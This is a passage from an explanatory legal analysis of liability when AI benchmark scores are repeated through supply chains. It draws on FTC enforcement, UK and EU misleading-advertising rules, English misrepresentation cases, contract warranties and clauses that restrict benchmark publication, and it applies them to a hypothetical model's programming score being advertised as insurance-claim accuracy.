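The FTC applied the doctrine again in 2026, to the suppliers of a service that Cox Media Group (CMG) resold. According to the FTC's complaint against MindSift, that company and a partner, 1010 Digital Works, offered small businesses a marketing service called "Active Listening". They also sold it to CMG on a white-label basis, so CMG could resell it under its own name. IBTimes UK's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group $880,000 Over Fake Phone Microphone Active Listening* reports that the marketing material promised the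 service would capture "every casual conversation between two consumers" through smart devices. The FTC alleged that the service collected no voice data.

The FTC accused both suppliers of deceiving customers and, in a separate count, of giving CMG the means to do so through marketing materials, sales pitches and answers to customers' questions. The FTC (2026) made the orders final on 27 August. CMG, the reseller, paid $880,000 of the $930,000 total, or about 95%, and each supplier paid $25,000. The split may reflect the companies' sizes or sales more than their blame.

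This case involved an invented capability, which is far cruder than a misplaced benchmark score. But the supply chain was the same, with a supplier, a reseller and business customers, and the case shows that the FTC may pursue several parties in that chain at once. Answers to customers' questions count too, so a developer could be liable if its sales engineer tells a reseller's customer that "82% applies to claims as well."

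The FTC seems to have narrowed its approach to AI toolmakers without relaxing it on performance claims. DiResta, in *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, draws the same contrast between Rytr and cases about what AI products can do. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy on companies that secretly steer their systems' answers for ideological ends while presenting them as accurate. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* reports that comments closed on 31 July and that the agency had not said when it might finish the policy. The proposed policy is not about evaluation scores, though an advertised high accuracy score could be one of the claims such a company made.

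California's SB 53 bans misleading statements by developers as well, but only about catastrophic risk, so it wouldn't cover M's programming score.

### Business-to-business rules in the UK and EU

The insurer is a business, so much European consumer law doesn't protect it, but the EU's Directive 2006/114/EC does. The directive defines misleading advertising as advertising that deceives, or is likely to deceive, the people it addresses or reaches, and that is likely to affect their economic behaviour or injure a competitor. National courts or authorities can require an advertiser to produce evidence for its factual claims.

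The UK's Business Protection from Misleading Marketing Regulations 2008 use nearly the same definition for advertising to traders. The words "or reaches" help when figures are copied, because a host's catalogue page could mislead an insurer the host never had in mind.

Both sets of rules also cover comparisons with competitors. A comparison must be objective and concern features that are material, relevant, verifiable and representative. M's developer would struggle to meet this standard if it published a launch table comparing M's 82%, scored with tools, to a rival's 79%, scored without them, and did not disclose this difference in testing.

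Misleading advertising is a criminal offence under the UK regulations, but a company has a defence if it relied on information from someone else and took all reasonable precautions. A reseller could therefore point to the developer's system card, but it would have to show that it had made some checks, such as comparing the tested version with the one it sells. The integrator would find the defence harder to use because the system card contained nothing about insurance.

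Public authorities enforce these regulations. A misled business that wants its money back usually relies on contract law or on misrepresentation.

### Misrepresentation, and figures that arrive second-hand

Mondaq's article on exaggerated AI claims, written for UK companies, says a business that buys an AI product because of claims about its capability may be able to sue for misrepresentation and breach of contract. The case is stronger the more confident the seller was and the further the product falls short of what the seller promised.

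In English law, a misrepresentation is a false statement of fact that leads someone to enter a contract. Old cases cover two of the forms defined above. In *Dimmock v Hallett* (1866), a seller of land described farms as let to tenants without mentioning that the tenants had given notice to leave. The statement was true but misleading because it was incomplete. In *With v O'Flanagan* (1936), a doctor selling his practice gave its income correctly, but his illness had ruined the business by the time the buyer signed. The court held that he should have corrected the outdated figure. If M's host replaced the model between the sales meeting and the signature, a court could likewise expect it to correct any outdated figures.

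Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, once the buyer shows that a statement was false and led to the contract, the seller has to prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. The integrator had good grounds to believe that M scored 82% on a programming benchmark, but none to believe that its tool was right on 82% of claims, which is what the insurer would have understood. The insurer doesn't lose its claim against the integrator merely because it could have checked the figure and didn't, a rule that goes back to *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881).

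The insurer has to show that the statement was false, which it could do by testing the tool on its own closed claims. A result such as 79% might be too close to 82% to prove anything. A legal claim over a wrong prediction is also weaker than one over a wrong fact.

The insurer can rely on the brochure even though the number came from elsewhere, because the integrator adopted the figure by printing it as its own. If the integrator had written that "the developer reports that M solved 82% of 500 programming tasks", it would have asserted much less, and the insurer would have little reason to complain unless the integrator had hinted that the result carried over to insurance claims.

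Suing the developer would be much harder. The insurer has no contract with it, so it would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care. English law does sometimes protect people who receive information indirectly:

| Case | Who received the information second-hand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963) | An advertising agency, which got a bank's credit reference through its own bank | A careless adviser can owe a duty, but this bank's disclaimer protected it |
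| *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989) | A house buyer, who received a valuation that the surveyor had made for the lender | The surveyor was liable, despite a disclaimer |
| *Caparo v Dickman* (1990) | An investor that relied on a company's published accounts | The auditors owed it no duty |

The surveyor knew that the buyer would very probably rely on the valuation for one particular purchase, whereas anyone could use the auditors' report for any purpose. M's system card is closer to the auditors' report, because the developer published it for everyone and did not know about the insurer. A sheet that the developer wrote for insurers and gave to the integrator to hand out would be closer to the valuation.

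The law varies by US state, but many courts draw on the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of US law. It limits liability for false business information given carelessly to a fairly small group that the supplier meant to guide or knew would receive it. Someone who makes a knowingly false statement, however, may be liable to anyone they had reason to expect would hear it through someone else. A developer that faked M's score could therefore be liable to far more people than one that overlooked a grading error.

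Even a favourable duty rule might not help this insurer. M's developer made a true statement about programming. Even if the correct score was 78%, the four-point error didn't cause the insurer's loss. The loss came from the integrator treating a programming score as an insurance score.

### How contracts move the risk

Sellers use contract terms to decide in advance who bears the loss if a model performs worse than its figures suggested. The most common term is "as is", under which the seller promises nothing about quality. ServiceNow, for example, offers third-party models "as-is" in its model cards. A deployer who accepts such terms generally can't claim that the model should have performed better.

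An "as is" clause doesn't entitle the seller to give false figures. In England, a clause that excludes liability for misrepresentation must be reasonable, and no seller can exclude liability for its own fraud. The FTC may disregard a routine disclaimer that conflicts with the advertisement. A US business buyer may have less protection in a private lawsuit, since a signed statement that it relied on nothing outside the contract can defeat a claim based on a brochure.

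A warranty moves the risk back to the seller. It is a contractual promise that something is true, and the buyer can recover its loss if it isn't. Suppose the integrator warrants 82% accuracy on claims, the tool gets 70% right, and the insurer handles 10,000 claims a year. That is 1,200 more mistakes than promised, and if each costs £50 to correct, the insurer loses £60,000. Damages for misrepresentation instead put the insurer roughly where it would have been if it had never signed. That might mean the price it paid and its set-up costs, less the value it got from the tool.

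A warranty about accuracy needs a test that allows for chance. The contract could require the integrator to run the tool on 500 closed claims that the insurer chooses, and require the tool to match the insurer's final decision on at least 400 of them, or 80%. A tool with a true match rate of 82% would fail this test about 11% of the time, and a tool with a true rate of 75% would pass less than 1% of the time. An integrator that wants a smaller risk of failing could ask for a lower threshold or more claims.

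The integrator would then want a matching promise from the host, which it is unlikely to get in full. The host can't know how M will perform on insurance claims, but it could reasonably warrant what it controls:

- the model version and reasoning effort that the endpoint runs
- whether the developer's filter is on
- notice, within a fixed number of days, of any change to these or to a published score

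The integrator could make a similar promise to the insurer. These duties to pass on conditions take little effort and would oblige each company to forward a correction. Mondaq also recommends audit rights, which let a buyer check a supplier's claims instead of waiting for a notice.

Caps on liability can leave the integrator with much of the loss. If the integrator owes the insurer £60,000 because the host secretly lowered the reasoning effort, but the host's liability is capped at the £20,000 in fees the integrator paid that year, the integrator bears the other £40,000. Before promising a customer any figure, small integrators should compare the cap on what they could owe the customer with the cap on what the host could owe them.

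### Clauses that restrict benchmarks

Some contracts prohibit customers from publishing their own test results. Software engineers call these "DeWitt clauses", after David DeWitt, a database researcher whose tests in the early 1980s embarrassed Oracle. Microsoft's licence terms for its SQL Server database have long required customers to get its written approval before disclosing benchmark results to a third party.

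AWS's general service terms were more open as of 2025. Customers could test its services and publish the results if they included everything needed to repeat the test. In return, AWS could test those customers' products and publish the results, even if the customers' own terms prohibited it.

Providers have a reason to require approval before customers publish benchmarks, because a customer can misconfigure a product and publish an unfairly low score. But AWS's condition deals with that problem by letting anyone who doubts the test repeat it. Requiring approval also lets the provider suppress accurate results. In 2003, New York's attorney general won a court order barring the security company Network Associates from using such a clause to restrict customers' benchmarks and reviews.

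A strict clause could leave the integrator worse off than if it had never run the test. It measured 75% on the host's endpoint, and the insurer is a "third party". If the clause applied, the integrator could break its contract by giving the insurer the correct figure, or mislead the insurer by leaving the developer's 82% uncorrected. It could avoid both by quoting no score, but the insurer would learn nothing. Before running a test, an integrator should negotiate the right to share its results with its own customers and ask for AWS's condition instead of an approval requirement.

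### Should the developer answer for repetition?

One position holds the developer responsible when others foreseeably repeat its figures. Developers publish headline scores to attract customers, and they know that hosts and resellers will copy the scores. Only the developer knows that M was the best of ten versions or that the grader wrongly passed 20 solutions. It also takes less work for one developer to publish a clear page than for a thousand integrators to investigate. If the developer loses nothing when others are misled, it has less reason to write the page.

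The other position is that each seller is responsible for its own claims. The integrator chose the words in the brochure, knew that its product read insurance documents, and could have tested it on some. The developer did none of this and may not know that the integrator exists. Similarly, under the FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, everyone who takes part directly in marketing health products, or has authority to control that marketing, must make sure that claims are truthful and check the support for them.

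A weakness of the first position is that almost any misuse of a well-known score is foreseeable in a general way. In the Rytr case, the FTC's chairman objected that such reasoning would condemn the makers of pencils and printers. Developers might respond by publishing fewer results, and they might cut safety results first because those attract the fewest customers. A developer's responsibility is easier to defend if it covers only repetition of the developer's own words, including its headlines, and not what others add.

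The second position is hard on small resellers. A company with five employees can't rerun a 500-task benchmark, let alone discover nine unreported versions. It would be blamed for a false figure it had copied carefully. The insurer might also win its case and recover nothing, because an integrator is much more likely than a large developer to run out of money.

On the brochure as written, the two positions give nearly the same answer. The integrator turned a programming score into an insurance claim, and the developer's statement included the kind of task. A supporter of developer responsibility could blame the developer only by arguing that sellers predictably drop such conditions and that it should have done more to stop them. Changing the facts shows where the positions differ:

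| What happened | Developer responsible for repetition | Each seller responsible for its own claims |
|---|---|---|
| The integrator wrote "82% accurate" from a properly labelled score | Mainly the integrator | The integrator |
| The developer gave partners a slide reading "82% accurate" | Mainly the developer | Both, since each made the claim |
| The integrator accurately quoted a programming score that the grader had inflated | The developer | The developer, and the integrator only if it failed to check what it could |
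| The host put 82% beside an endpoint it knew scored 75% | Mainly the host | The host |
| The developer corrected the score and the integrator ignored the notice | The integrator, after the notice | The integrator, after the notice |
| The developer's headline omitted the conditions, which were on page 140 of its system card, and the integrator copied the headline | The developer | The integrator, and the developer for its own headline |

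The sources agree that a company answers for facts it knows and leaves out, conditions it removes, and figures it keeps using after a correction, and that the developer answers for errors only it could have found. These responsibilities don't require a company to verify everything upstream.

Disagreement is greatest when a headline figure appears far from its conditions. The FTC's approach to advertising supports holding the developer responsible for its own headline, since a note on page 140 is unlikely to correct what most readers take from the first line. But the integrator had a link to the model card and was about to sell a product based on the number. It seems right to hold both responsible, with the developer bearing more when the omitted condition was hard to find and the integrator bearing more when it was obvious. Courts already divide losses between defendants in many kinds of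 case, and Colorado's new AI law allocates fault between developers and deployers.

When responsibility is shared, the insurer may have to sue two companies that blame each other. It can reduce this problem by getting the accuracy warranty from the integrator, the company it pays, and leaving the integrator to recover whatever its contracts with the host or the developer allow.
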